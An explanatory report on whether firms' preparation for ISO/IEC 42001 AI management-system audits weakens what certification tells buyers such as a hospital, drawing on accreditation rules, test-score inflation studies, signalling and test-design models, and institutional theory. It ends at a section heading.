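# Whether audit preparation weakens what certification tells outsiders about AI safety

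## How certification works and who is paid to prepare for it

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation, product or system meets a named standard. People rely on it when they cannot check for themselves. Organisations can buy help in getting certified from consultants, trainers, template sellers and software firms. People have long asked whether such help makes quality and environmental certificates less informative, and the same question now arises for AI.

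Suppose a hospital group is choosing software that drafts discharge letters from patients' records. The group asks the supplier how it keeps the AI model from inventing facts, and the supplier sends a two-page certificate. The certificate names the certification body, which is the firm that audited the supplier and issued the certificate. It also bears the mark of an accreditation body, which checks certification bodies for competence and impartiality. Finally, it lists an expiry date, the activities the audit covered, and the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in 2023 and covers how organisations manage AI.

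The buyer can first check that the certificate is real. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, cannot confirm this, because it writes standards but does not certify anyone or accredit certifiers, as its page *How to verify an accredited certification* explains. The same page points buyers to CertSearch, a global database of accredited certificates. A match there is good evidence that the certificate is real, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that it is not, at least for a German certificate. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, tells certification bodies in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it will not object if they stay out of the database, and that putting data there voluntarily may even be unlawful.

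Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for certification bodies, certification is supposed to demonstrate that the client's management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the client's stated policy and objectives, and has been effectively implemented (ISO, 2015). The management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and reviews through which the supplier runs its work. Even a genuine certificate therefore gives the hospital no direct evidence of how often the software invents a medication in the letters. If everything went as intended, the hospital has learned that someone at the supplier is responsible for this problem and has a working procedure for handling it. That could be worth a lot or very little, depending on what the supplier did to prepare for the audit.

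### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes but not for the results or products the organisation delivers. Most of what researchers know about such standards comes from two older ones.

ISO 9001, the quality standard, requires an organisation to show that it consistently provides products and services that meet customers' and legal requirements. ISO's survey counted 1,611,729 valid certificates at the end of 2025, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), a summary by Global ACI, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies.

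Under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, an organisation must identify its effects on the environment, set objectives for them and keep improving how it manages them. The same survey counted 739,390 valid certificates.

New editions of both standards came out in 2026, so all of those certificates refer to earlier texts. In the introduction to the new ISO 14001, ISO (2026) warns that adopting the requirements will not "in itself guarantee optimal environmental outcomes", and adds that two organisations doing similar work can both conform with different performance goals. If the same logic holds for AI, a supplier with a lenient target for invented facts can hold the same certificate as a supplier with a strict one.

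### From gap analysis to recertification

Preparation starts well before an auditor arrives. NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority and a certification body, describes the usual order for ISO/IEC 42001. The client reads the standard, compares its present practice with the requirements (a gap analysis), builds or changes its management system to close the gaps, and only then asks for a quotation. ISO's guide for companies moving to its new environmental standard, ISO 14001:2026, also lists a gap analysis among the first steps.

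A gap analysis lists what a supplier is missing, and the supplier can usually close each gap in more than one way. A supplier with no procedure for reporting incidents, for example, can simply write one, or it can write one and get its engineers to use it, which takes longer and meets more resistance. The written procedure will be the same in both cases.

The organisation then carries out an internal audit, checking itself against the standard with its own staff or somebody it hires. Senior managers review the results and decide what to correct. The outside auditor will later look at the records of both steps for evidence that the organisation finds and fixes its own faults.

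The outside audit has two stages. Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, gives typical durations from her work at Schellman, a certification firm. Stage 1 takes one or two days. The auditor mostly reviews documents: the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk, and the statement of applicability, the client's list of controls it has chosen to apply. The auditor then tells the client about any areas of concern, which may become formal findings of nonconformity at stage 2 if the client doesn't address them.

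Stage 2 usually follows four to twelve weeks later. If more than six months pass, the client may have to repeat stage 1. NSAI calls stage 1 a "readiness assessment". The ordinary procedure gives the client a preview of the auditor's objections and some weeks to deal with them. This is sensible if certification is meant to improve companies, but less helpful to a hospital that wants to know what a supplier was like before the supplier knew what the auditor would look for.

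In stage 2, which takes three to nine days or more, the auditor reads records and meets the people responsible for the controls to check whether the system operates. NSAI sets the length of its audits from the number of employees who work on AI, then adjusts for factors such as the complexity of the systems and the sensitivity of their uses. At the end of the audit, the audit team reports its findings and makes a recommendation, and the certification body decides whether to issue the certificate.

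The certificate lasts three years. Each year the certification body returns for a surveillance audit, which according to Tamura takes about a third as long as the initial audit, or two to five days and sometimes more. Surveillance auditors often check a sample of the controls, whereas the initial audit covers every control in scope. After three years the client goes through recertification and a new cycle begins.

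With two surveillance visits between the initial audit and recertification, Tamura's ranges add up to between 8 and 21 days of auditing in three years. Large clients will get more. The client also knows when the main visits will happen, since applicants agree the dates of both stages with NSAI in advance. On all the other days, the hospital relies on the supplier to carry on as it did when the auditor was there.

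### Who pays whom

The client pays the consultant, if it uses one, to prepare it for the audit, and pays the certification body to carry out the audit. The certification body pays fees to the accreditation body that supervises it. The hospital has no contract with any of the three and pays them only through the price of the software. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a legally enforceable agreement between the certification body and its client, according to the clause-by-clause summary in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2016) by IAS, an American accreditation body.

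These parties want somewhat different things. A consultant does well when clients pass, whatever else happens. A certification body needs a reputation for rigour, but it also needs clients, who can switch to a competitor if they find an audit unpleasant. According to IAS, ISO/IEC 17021-1 addresses this problem by requiring a certification body to evaluate its finances and sources of income and demonstrate, at the start and continually, that commercial pressures do not compromise its impartiality. It is unclear how convincingly a firm can demonstrate impartiality towards the customers who supply most of its revenue.

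Accreditation is meant to guard against this. The accreditor assesses the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, much as the certification body assesses its clients against ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001. But the accreditor is two steps removed from the supplier's engineers and, like the certification body, is paid by the organisations it assesses.

### The rule against certifying one's own work

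ISO/IEC 17021-1 is much stricter about a different conflict of interest, in which a certification body helps build a management system and then audits it. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, describes the risks as self-interest and self-assessment. The certification body would be paid for both the help and the audit, and it would be assessing its own work.

Clause 5.2.5 therefore forbids a certification body, and any entity under its organisational control, to "offer or provide management system consultancy", as quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021). The ban covers consultancy for any company, even one that the certification body will never audit. ISO defines consultancy as "participation in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system", such as writing a client's manuals or procedures or giving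 it specific advice or solutions.

Several other clauses block the more obvious ways around this. If a company related to the certification body has advised a client, the recognised remedy is for the certification body not to certify that client's system for at least two years after the advice ends. The same interval applies to a certification body that has carried out a client's internal audits, and to individual auditors who have worked for the client as consultants. A certification body may not outsource its audits to a consultancy or market itself jointly with one. *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020), a policy of the Malaysian accreditor Standards Malaysia, spells out the marketing rule: a certification body may not suggest that certification would be simpler, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant, and it must act against consultants who make such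 promises about it.

### What lies outside the rule

All of these duties fall on certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not prevent an independent consultant, with no ties to the firm that will do the audit, from writing the supplier's entire manual, running its internal audit and coaching its staff on what the auditor is likely to ask. ISO wrote the standard to keep auditors impartial, and the impartiality rule does not cover how much of a client's system is the client's own.

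Training is also outside the rule, within limits. ISO does not count a course as consultancy so long as the trainer, who may come from the certification body, provides generic information and no solutions specific to the client. The trainer may explain what a requirement means and share best practice that is not confidential. Standards Malaysia treats a course as consultancy if it goes beyond general principles and advises a company in detail on, for example, its procedures or work instructions, but it exempts quick answers to casual questions. It would be hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular training session had stayed within these limits.

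The certification body itself can also sell a pre-assessment, a trial inspection before the real one. BSI, the British standards body and an accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, offers one. Its *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Pre-Certification Assessment* describes an informal review that highlights gaps and weaknesses "that could hinder certification", and lists a lower risk of failing the formal audit among the benefits. Tamura describes a similar optional readiness assessment, after which the client can address the gaps before the official process begins. The Malaysian policy permits such assessments if they aim solely at determining readiness and the certification body keeps documents to prove it.

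The key distinction is therefore between pointing out a gap and telling the client how to fill it. This keeps the auditor from having to judge its own solutions, but it protects the hospital less, because a client who hears from an auditor exactly what is missing can take the list to a consultant the same week.

Some harder cases involve people with two jobs. The rule lets certification bodies contract individual auditors, and European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* concerns several certification bodies where most contracted auditors also worked as consultants. European Accreditation's *Question 37.13 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* raises the case of contracted auditors who are also employees of certified organisations, often as quality or environmental managers. The two-year interval prevents such people from auditing their own recent clients. They can still prepare some companies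 for audits while auditing others, and their auditing experience presumably makes them good at that preparation.

### Other kinds of outside assurance

Instead of a management-system certificate, the hospital could have asked for an attestation report, in which an accountant gives a written opinion on whether a company's controls meet stated criteria. The main example is SOC 2, which American software companies commonly use to reassure customers about security. A certificate is a page or two long and records that the company passed. A SOC 2 report describes the company's system at length, and the fuller version ("type 2") also covers a period of months and lists the accountant's tests and their results. A reader who continues past the opinion on the first pages can find exceptions that would never appear on a certificate.

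A product or model test comes closer to what the hospital wanted to know. Somebody runs the software on a set of patient records and counts the errors. The result holds for the version tested and for records like those in the test, but the supplier may replace the model a month later. When a test or inspection leads to a formal product certificate, a rule similar to the one above applies. According to Standards Malaysia's summary of ISO/IEC 17065, a certification body may not certify a product it has designed, made or maintained.

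Finally, an outsider can audit a company's safety claims. This matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company might claim that its safeguards prevent a certain kind of misuse, or that a new model is unlikely to evade human control. The auditor examines whether the evidence supports the claim. The company has usually chosen the claim, and there may be no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough, so the result depends mostly on the auditor's judgement and on what the company lets the auditor see.

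A company can prepare documents and interviews for a certificate, records of controls for an attestation report, and the model itself for a test. For a safety claim, it can select the evidence.

### The question

Audit preparation here means everything an organisation does, or pays others to do, because an audit is coming. Some of it is remediation, which changes working practice and lasts after the audit, as when engineers start reporting incidents. Some of it is rehearsal, which improves answers and documents but leaves practice unchanged, as when an organisation writes a procedure that nobody reads. The same consultant can easily sell both, perhaps without being sure which one the client is buying.

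The hospital sees only that the supplier passed. What it can conclude about how the supplier works on an ordinary day depends on how much of the preparation that organisations buy is remediation, how much is rehearsal, and how well auditors can tell the two apart.

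## How preparation changes what a pass means

Besides remediation and rehearsal, a supplier has at least four ways to improve its chances of passing an audit, and the hospital could receive the same two-page certificate after any of them.

Staging means behaving as the standard requires only while the auditor is present. For example, the supplier's engineers might log every invented medication during the week of the audit and stop the following Monday. Unlike rehearsal, staging changes working practice for a few days, so an auditor who watches the engineers at their desks will see genuine logging.

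Narrowing the scope means excluding from the audit the activities, sites or products most likely to fail. The supplier might certify the team that runs its appointment reminders and leave out the discharge letters. Everything the auditor sees would still be true. The certificate lists the activities in scope, so buyers can spot the omission, but only if they read the list and know the company well enough to notice what is missing.

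Auditor shopping means choosing the auditor who seems most lenient. The client changes who judges it without changing itself. Companies also choose auditors for their price or availability, so an outsider can't infer much from the choice.

Fabrication means producing false evidence for an audit, such as minutes of a management review that never took place. It differs from rehearsal, though the two can look similar, because a procedure that nobody reads is still a real document, and an auditor can ask the engineers whether they read it.

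### Hard cases

Suppose the supplier buys a set of policy templates, puts its own name at the top and passes the audit. Nobody on the staff has read the incident procedure, so on the day of the audit this is rehearsal. That autumn a new head of engineering finds the procedure, thinks it is sensible and gets the team to follow it. This changes working practice lastingly, so the template has become remediation. The distinction depends on whether people follow the procedure, regardless of whether the company bought it or wrote it. Nobody, including the auditor and the supplier, could have classified the purchase correctly on the day of the audit, because the answer depended on what people did months later.

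A mock interview is harder to judge. A consultant plays the auditor and asks an engineer what she does when the model invents a drug. She may know but explain it badly, in which case the practice helps the real auditor form a true impression. Or she may learn the right answer in the session and recite it a week later without ever having done what it describes. Both cases count as rehearsal under the definition, because her answers improve and her work stays the same, but only the second misleads the auditor. Whether preparation changed the work is therefore a separate question from whether it gave the auditor a more accurate picture.

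In a full dry run, an outside firm goes through the whole audit in advance and gives the client a list of faults. What kind of preparation this is depends on what the client does with the list. Suppose the firm checks twenty incident records and finds six incomplete. The client can fill in those six, or it can find out why engineers leave the form unfinished. One could later tell which the client did by checking records that the dry run didn't examine. Education researchers use much the same method to find out whether students who score higher have learned more.

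### Evidence from school tests

The management researcher Olivier Boiral has compared ISO certificates with degrees. Research on school tests is useful here because researchers can give the same students a second test that nobody prepared them for, which is difficult to do with audits.

In *Measuring Up* (2008), Daniel Koretz, a professor of education at Harvard, imagines a magazine publisher who picks interns partly by how many of 40 words they know. The 40 words are a good sample of the many thousands an applicant might know. If somebody teaches applicants those 40 words just before the test, nearly everyone scores well and the ranking mostly reflects who paid attention to the lesson, even though the test itself is sound. Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in proficiency in the wider subject. An auditor who reads some of the incident records and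 interviews some of the engineers is also taking a sample.

Koretz distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Teaching more effectively, teaching more and working harder produce real gains unless schools carry them too far, and cheating produces none. The other three (reallocation, alignment and coaching) can produce either real gains or misleading scores. Reallocation means moving lessons and homework towards what the test covers, and Koretz considers alignment the same thing with a more appealing name. Students whose teachers reallocate learn the material on the test, so their scores mislead only when they have learned less of something else that also matters. Coaching on small details of the test, such as how to eliminate wrong multiple-choice answers, can make scores overstate even what students know about the tested material.

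Reallocation can happen in audits too. A company might shift real effort from controls that auditors rarely check to those they usually check. This counts as remediation, because the company's practice has changed and the change lasts. But an outsider who assumes the audited controls are typical of the company will overrate it.

Koretz also gives a case where coaching makes scores more accurate. Young children who have never filled in bubbles on a machine-marked answer sheet may lose marks for reasons unrelated to what they know, and a few minutes of practice removes the problem. Companies facing their first audit may well have the same trouble with a statement of applicability.

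In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied score inflation among third-graders in a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. Mathematics scores fell when the new test came in and then recovered, as they usually do. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 students in 36 schools. The median school scored 4.3 on the new test and about 3.7 on the old one, a gap of six academic months. The national midpoint for that time of year was 3.7, so the district looked comfortably above average in mathematics only on the test it was preparing students for.

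Lack of effort on a test that didn't count seems a poor explanation for the lower scores. When Koretz and colleagues gave another group of students a parallel version of the new test, the scores came within about one academic month of the district's own. This result also suggests that teachers had mostly prepared students for this type of test rather than for particular questions, although practice from the first sitting could have raised the second score a little. Students scored seven academic months lower on a further test that covered the same mathematics but included some open-ended questions, even after the researchers adjusted for its harder format. The evidence in reading was mixed. The gap on that kind of test was three months, and the median school did about equally well on the old and new multiple-choice tests.

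*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a newer comparison covering the whole United States, compares state tests, which have consequences for schools, with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which has much lower stakes. Between 2009 and 2024, scores rose faster on the state tests than on the national one, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Coaching is only one possible cause, since the tests also differ in content. The trends still correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83, so states that improved on one test had usually improved on the other. If certification resembles this case, preparation makes the results look too favorable, but they remain useful.

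Certification audits follow a published standard closely. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that such a close match between test and standard does not prevent score inflation. According to Education Week (2008), some of the worst inflation on record occurred in Kentucky, whose tests followed the state's own standards. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the tests than to better knowledge.

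Score inflation depends on being able to predict the test, because a teacher who knows nothing about this year's questions or format can only teach the subject. A company preparing for certification can buy the standard. It also agrees the dates with the auditor and hears the auditor's concerns at stage 1, before the main audit.

### What a pass is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this could matter to the hospital. Call a firm sound if it works on an ordinary day as the standard requires, and unsound if it doesn't. The probability that a firm is sound, given that it has passed, is then

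P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(pass | sound) × P(sound) + P(pass | unsound) × P(unsound)]

In an example with made-up numbers, 50 of 100 firms are sound. With no preparation, sound firms pass 95% of the time and unsound ones 30%. On average, 47.5 sound firms and 15 unsound ones get the certificate, so a firm that passed has a 76% chance of being sound. The hospital would have put that chance at 50% before the audit, so it learns a good deal from the pass.

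If every firm rehearses, the pass rate for sound firms rises only from 95% to 98%, because they had little room to improve, while the rate for unsound firms rises from 30% to 85%. The certificate holders are now 49 sound firms and 42.5 unsound ones. The chance that a holder is sound falls to 54%, so the hospital learns almost nothing from a pass.

Suppose next that the same preparation also makes half of the unsound firms sound. There are now 75 sound firms, and with the same pass rates of 98% and 85%, a certificate holder has a 78% chance of being sound. The chance before any audit was already 75%, so the pass adds less than three percentage points. Someone who looked only at certificate holders might still conclude that the certificate was working as well as ever, because 78% is slightly higher than the 76% without preparation.

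| Preparation | Sound firms out of 100 | Pass rates, sound and unsound | Chance that a holder is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 95% and 30% | 76% |
| Rehearsal only | 50 | 98% and 85% | 54% |
| Remediation only | 75 | 95% and 30% | 90% |
| Both | 75 | 98% and 85% | 78% |

Evidence that certificate holders are sound is therefore not evidence that the certificate separates sound firms from unsound ones, or vice versa. Whether holders are sound depends partly on how many firms were sound to begin with, while how well the certificate separates firms depends on the ratio of the two pass rates. Without preparation, a sound firm is about 3.2 times as likely to pass as an unsound one, but after rehearsal it is only about 1.15 times as likely. A health ministry that wants fewer invented medications nationwide could welcome the result in the last row of the table, because the number of unsound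 firms has halved. But in every row, the certificate is no help to a hospital choosing among three suppliers that all hold it.

A failure would still be informative. With both kinds of preparation, a firm that fails has only a 29% chance of being sound. But only about five firms in 100 fail, and buyers seldom hear about them. A buyer usually just sees that a supplier has no certificate, which could also mean that it never applied.

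The example also assumes that every firm applies. If only 10 of the 50 unsound firms applied, a certified firm would have an 85% chance of being sound, even with the very high pass rates that rehearsal produces. A certificate that nearly every applicant gets can therefore be informative if most unsound firms don't apply. Whether they apply depends on what getting certified would cost them.

### When only good firms find it worth paying

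Economists have studied this as signalling since Michael Spence's work in 1973. A signal is an action that takes money or effort, and that people take partly because others will draw conclusions from it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give the usual two-part condition: observers want to give better treatment to better types, and taking the action one step further is easier for better types. When both parts hold, there is an equilibrium in which each type chooses a different level of the action, so an observer can infer the type exactly, even though everyone is acting to influence observers.

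Suppose a pass-or-fail certificate brings a supplier $100,000 of extra profit. A sound firm spends $40,000 to get it, mostly on writing down what it already does. An unsound firm would have to spend $150,000 building the whole system first, so it doesn't apply. But if a consultant offers to write the manual and coach the staff for $70,000, the unsound firm applies too, and a buyer can no longer use the certificate to tell the two firms apart.

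In this theory, however, certification can still separate the two firms after it becomes cheaper. If preparation halved both firms' costs, to $20,000 and $75,000, a standard twice as demanding would restore the original costs and the separation between the firms. Help does lasting harm if it removes the sound firm's cost advantage, because a stricter standard then raises costs equally for every firm. Signaling also uses up resources even when it works. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate that N candidates in a winner-take-all contest together waste (N−1)/N of the surplus, so four suppliers competing for one contract would waste three quarters of it.

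Firms that are better at running a business need not be better at audits, but Spence's condition lets firms differ in only one respect. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) give each agent two hidden traits: its natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were judging, and its gaming ability, which is how easily it can push the visible action higher. Their main result is that as the stakes rise, or as manipulation becomes easier, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

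The simplified version in the paper on manipulable data makes the reason easy to see. An agent's visible score there is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is how strongly the observer rewards the score, and m is how readily agents in general respond. Let m be 1, and take one firm with a natural action of 6 and a gaming ability of 1, and another with 4 and 5. If nobody rewards the score, the firms score 6 and 4, in the right order. If β is 0.5, both score 6.5. If β is 1, they score 7 and 9, and the worse firm comes out ahead. Consultants could enter this formula in two places. They may make manipulation easier for everyone, which raises m, or lend gaming ability to firms that have little of their own, which could even reduce the differences between firms that cause the muddle.

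*Muddled Information* also shows that letting more observers see agents' actions can worsen the information that existing observers get. If an insurer starts giving discounts for a certificate that hospitals already use, suppliers have more reason to game it, and the hospitals may learn less from it even though the audit has not changed.

### Designing a test that people will try to fake

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask what the best test would be if its designer knew that people would falsify what goes into it. They use "falsification" broadly, to include both teaching to the test and defeat devices, the software that lowers a car's emissions during official testing. In this report's terms, it covers rehearsal and staging as well as fabrication.

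In their model, an approver wants to accept every agent whose true quality is above a threshold and reject the rest. Each agent wants approval whatever its quality, and can secretly present itself as better than it is, at a cost that grows with the size of the exaggeration. The main result is that the best test sets a higher standard than the approver needs and relies on good agents exaggerating to meet it.

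For example, suppose quality runs from −10 to 10, the true threshold is 0, approval is worth $100,000, and each point of exaggeration costs $20,000. If the passing score is 0, a firm at −4 profits by spending $80,000 to fake four points. If the passing score is 5, that firm would have to spend $180,000 to fake nine points, so it gives up. A firm at 2 spends $60,000 to fake three points and passes, as the approver wants, because the firm is good enough. All the acceptable firms pass and no unacceptable ones do. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification".

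This works so well only when faking is expensive. If each point costs $8,000, even requiring a perfect 10 will not keep out a firm at −1, which can fake eleven points for $88,000. The best test then approves such a firm 12% of the time without any faking, so that it gains nothing by cheating. This lets some bad firms through but stops them from passing every time. When faking becomes cheaper still, the designer must also turn away some good firms. In this model, a consultant who makes rehearsal cheap harms the approver even if the designer responds perfectly.

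Detection can help because an approver who can see how much an agent has falsified can discount a good result accordingly, which deters some falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking takes little effort or expense. When it takes none, a test without detection gives the approver no useful information.

An evaluator can't always make up for manipulation by testing more. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer who keeps a worker on probation and is free to choose how intensively to test. A bad worker can see which test is coming and manipulate it, and the need to deter this limits how intensively she can test. According to *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), a single round of testing can be better or worse than testing in sequence, depending on whether the agent manipulates or invests in real improvement.

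### The case that preparation erodes certificates

The worry about audit preparation can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Preparation helps weak organisations to pass more than it helps strong ones.
2. It does so without a matching change in practice.
3. Outsiders cannot see how much preparation an organisation has used.
4. Market forces do not correct the problem.

If all four are true, a pass carries, and will continue to carry, less information than it would without preparation. None of the four is obviously true of every certificate.

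Arithmetic supports the first premise, because a firm that already passes 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from a consultant, while a firm at 30% can gain up to 70. A little evidence from the SAT, the American college admissions test, points the same way. FairTest's *Redux* reports that 34 students of a tutor called Kaplan gained 78 points on average in mathematics, and that those who had started lower gained more. But some students with low first scores had a bad day and would have improved anyway, and Briggs, replying to Kaplan, objected that the samples were small and the students self-selected.

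Preparation can make a certificate more informative, because some strong organisations would otherwise fail for trivial reasons. A twelve-person company may handle every incident well and have nothing in writing. Suppose half of all firms are sound, and such problems hold their pass rate down to 60%, against 30% for unsound firms. If a consultant raises these rates to 95% and 35%, the chance that a certified firm is sound rises from 67% to 73%. Similarly, a few minutes with an answer sheet made test scores more informative for the young children Koretz describes. Whether preparation favours weak firms depends on why firms would fail without it, which may well differ between a first certificate and a third renewal.

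Preparation may also help less than its sellers suggest. Commercial SAT courses used to advertise combined gains of more than 100 points, and some private tutors claimed over 200, according to *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*. Briggs estimated the real effect of commercial courses at about 3 to 20 points on the verbal section and 10 to 28 on mathematics. Studies without a control group had found effects four to five times as large as those in studies with one. A consultant's record of clients who passed also lacks a control group, so it may overstate how much the preparation helped.

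The school results are the best evidence here for the second premise, that practice does not change to match, because scores in that urban district rose on one test and not on another. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. *Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the school evidence and considers other possible causes of inflated scores, including lax test security and cheating by educators. If those were the main causes, the parallel in certification would be fabrication, and better policing might help more than redesigning the audit.

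The more serious objection is that people often end up doing what they have prepared to say they do, as the engineers with the bought template did. There is some evidence of this from hospitals. The review *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* describes a 2014 study by Devkaran and O'Farrell that followed 23 measures of quality and compliance through a hospital's accreditation cycle (accreditation is what this report calls certification). Compliance dropped immediately after the inspectors' survey, which looks like staging. It then stopped falling, which would fit if some of the preparation had lasted. The plateau alone doesn't prove this, because compliance could have settled at about its level before preparation began.

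The third premise, that outsiders can't see how much preparation an organisation has used, is nearly true of an ordinary certificate. The hospital could ask the supplier whether it hired a consultant, but it would not learn from a yes whether the consultant had changed anything. Buyers can avoid being fooled without seeing this. A sensible buyer knows that firms prepare, guesses how much, and discounts every certificate accordingly. The buyer in the rehearsal example who says 54% is making no mistake, but she can't separate the 49 sound holders from the 42.5 unsound ones, because she has applied the same discount to all of them. To do better, she would need to know how much each firm had prepared, and how. Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that in models like Frankel and Kartik's, manipulation does not distort information when everyone knows each agent's gaming ability.

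The main difficulty for the fourth premise is that markets can correct for a weak certificate. Strict certification bodies can earn a reputation that good firms will pay for, and good firms can stop displaying a certificate that has become too easy to get. Harbaugh and To (2017) show that when the audience has some information of its own, the senders with the strongest incentive to boast about good news are the weakest of those who have it. If the standard behind the news is weak enough, keeping quiet can be an equilibrium. A well-known supplier might then look better without the certificate on its website, and buyers would learn to draw the right conclusion.

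That remedy helps firms that buyers already know something about. A new supplier with no reputation can't safely stay silent. Competition among sellers of preparation may not help either. In *Markets for Rhetorical Services*, Barron and Powell model an agency that sells clients help in persuading an audience. They find that, under some conditions, communication breaks down completely when the agency is free to design its own service. This can hurt the clients as well as the audience, but each client still has a reason to buy because it would look worse than its rivals without the help.

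Competition among buyers has a similar flaw. In an illustration by Frankel and Kartik, buyers who keep adjusting the score's weight to what the data justify will settle on 0.7. They would make more accurate decisions at 0.6, because firms would manipulate less and the scores would be more informative. But at 0.6 the improved scores would justify a weight of about 0.75, so any single buyer would do better by relying on them more than the others do, and the weight would drift back up. A hospital that decided on its own to rely less on certificates would lose useful information, and suppliers would go on preparing for everybody else. Only a regulator, or a group of hospitals that buy together and keep to their agreement, could hold the weight at 0.6.

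## Ceremonial and substantive adoption of standards

In economic models of faking, a firm compares the cost of faking with the value of approval. Sociologists offer another explanation, in which a company can end up with procedures it doesn't follow without anyone intending to deceive. The outsiders who rely on the procedures may also prefer not to examine them too closely.

This account goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which draws many of its examples from schools and hospitals. The paper sets out a theory but does not test it.

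### Why organisations adopt what outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan distinguish an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. The formal structure is a blueprint of the departments, positions and programmes, with the goals and policies that link them. Researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspections too vague to coordinate anything. Theorists since Max Weber had mostly assumed that organisations draw up blueprints because they coordinate complicated work efficiently, but given these findings, efficiency alone could hardly explain why blueprints were so common.

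Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt certain structures because outsiders expect them. Laws, professions, courts and public opinion shape ideas about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths, though they can be true, because people take them for granted without checking whether they work in the case at hand. An organisation with the expected structures looks responsible, which brings it support, loans and protection from blame. For example, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces them. Economic forecasts that nobody reads can also help, because managers whose plans have failed can use them to show investors that they followed a prudent procedure.

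Meyer and Rowan therefore argue that adopting such structures improves an organisation's chances of survival, even if its work gets no more efficient. The same applies to the hospital's software supplier. Without an AI policy, it looks careless to a purchasing department even if its discharge letters are excellent, so it will want a policy whatever its engineers think. Getting one takes little effort, since the parts are, in Meyer and Rowan's words, "littered around the societal landscape", and policy templates are now sold online.

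### Why they keep these structures apart from daily work

Meyer and Rowan identify two problems that arise once an organisation has adopted the structures. General rules often fit particular work badly, as when a compulsory curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in a class. Rules from different sources can also contradict each other. Suppose the supplier's new policy requires a clinician to approve every change to the model, while its contract with the hospital requires it to fix faults within a day. If its only clinician works only on Tuesdays, the supplier can't follow both rules when a fault reported on a Thursday requires a change to the model.

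The supplier could drop the policy and lose the customers who expect it, or follow it to the letter and break its contract. It could also admit that the policy doesn't work, or promise a better one next year, but either way it would be telling customers that its present system is no good. Meyer and Rowan consider similar options and find that each has drawbacks. They argue that organisations mostly keep the policy and let the work carry on separately, which is known as decoupling. In the supplier's case, the engineers fix the fault on Wednesday, and the clinician signs a batch of approvals the following week.

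Several habits keep policy and work apart. Managers delegate to professionals without watching them closely, and goals become vague. Organisations also avoid data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. Staff settle problems among themselves, outside the rules, so the ability to get along with people becomes very valuable. Work in such an organisation can be orderly and even good, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether this decoupling makes organisations less effective overall.

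### Why inspection stays superficial

A close inspection would threaten a decoupled organisation by recording the gap between its policy and its work. It would also suggest that somebody doubts the staff's competence or honesty, and the organisation depends on people trusting each other to do their jobs. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect organisations to keep inspection rare and ceremonial.

They also expect outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees, government departments and individuals to accept credentials at face value, because settled categories give them more stability than whatever an inspection might turn up. The hospital's purchasing department may well have similar reasons. Accepting the certificate gives it a defensible file and lets it sign the contract. If it investigates and finds approvals signed in batches, it has to do something about them, and the next supplier may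 be no better.

This is a reason to doubt that markets will correct a weak certificate. Strict certification bodies can charge more only if buyers want to know which suppliers are sound, and a buyer who mainly wants defensible paperwork has little reason to pay for strictness.

The theory applies much more to some organisations than to others. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that it is harder to discredit a high school graduate. Software that drafts discharge letters falls somewhere in between, because the hospital could count the errors with some effort. The risk that a frontier developer's next model will evade human control is much harder to observe, so one would expect more ceremony there. An organisation's work can also become easier or harder to judge over time. According to Meyer and Rowan, American schools went from giving specific training,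 which people judged by strict criteria, to offering vaguely defined services, which people judge by certification. A good public test for invented medications would make the supplier's software easier to judge.

### How consultants and auditors spread the same forms

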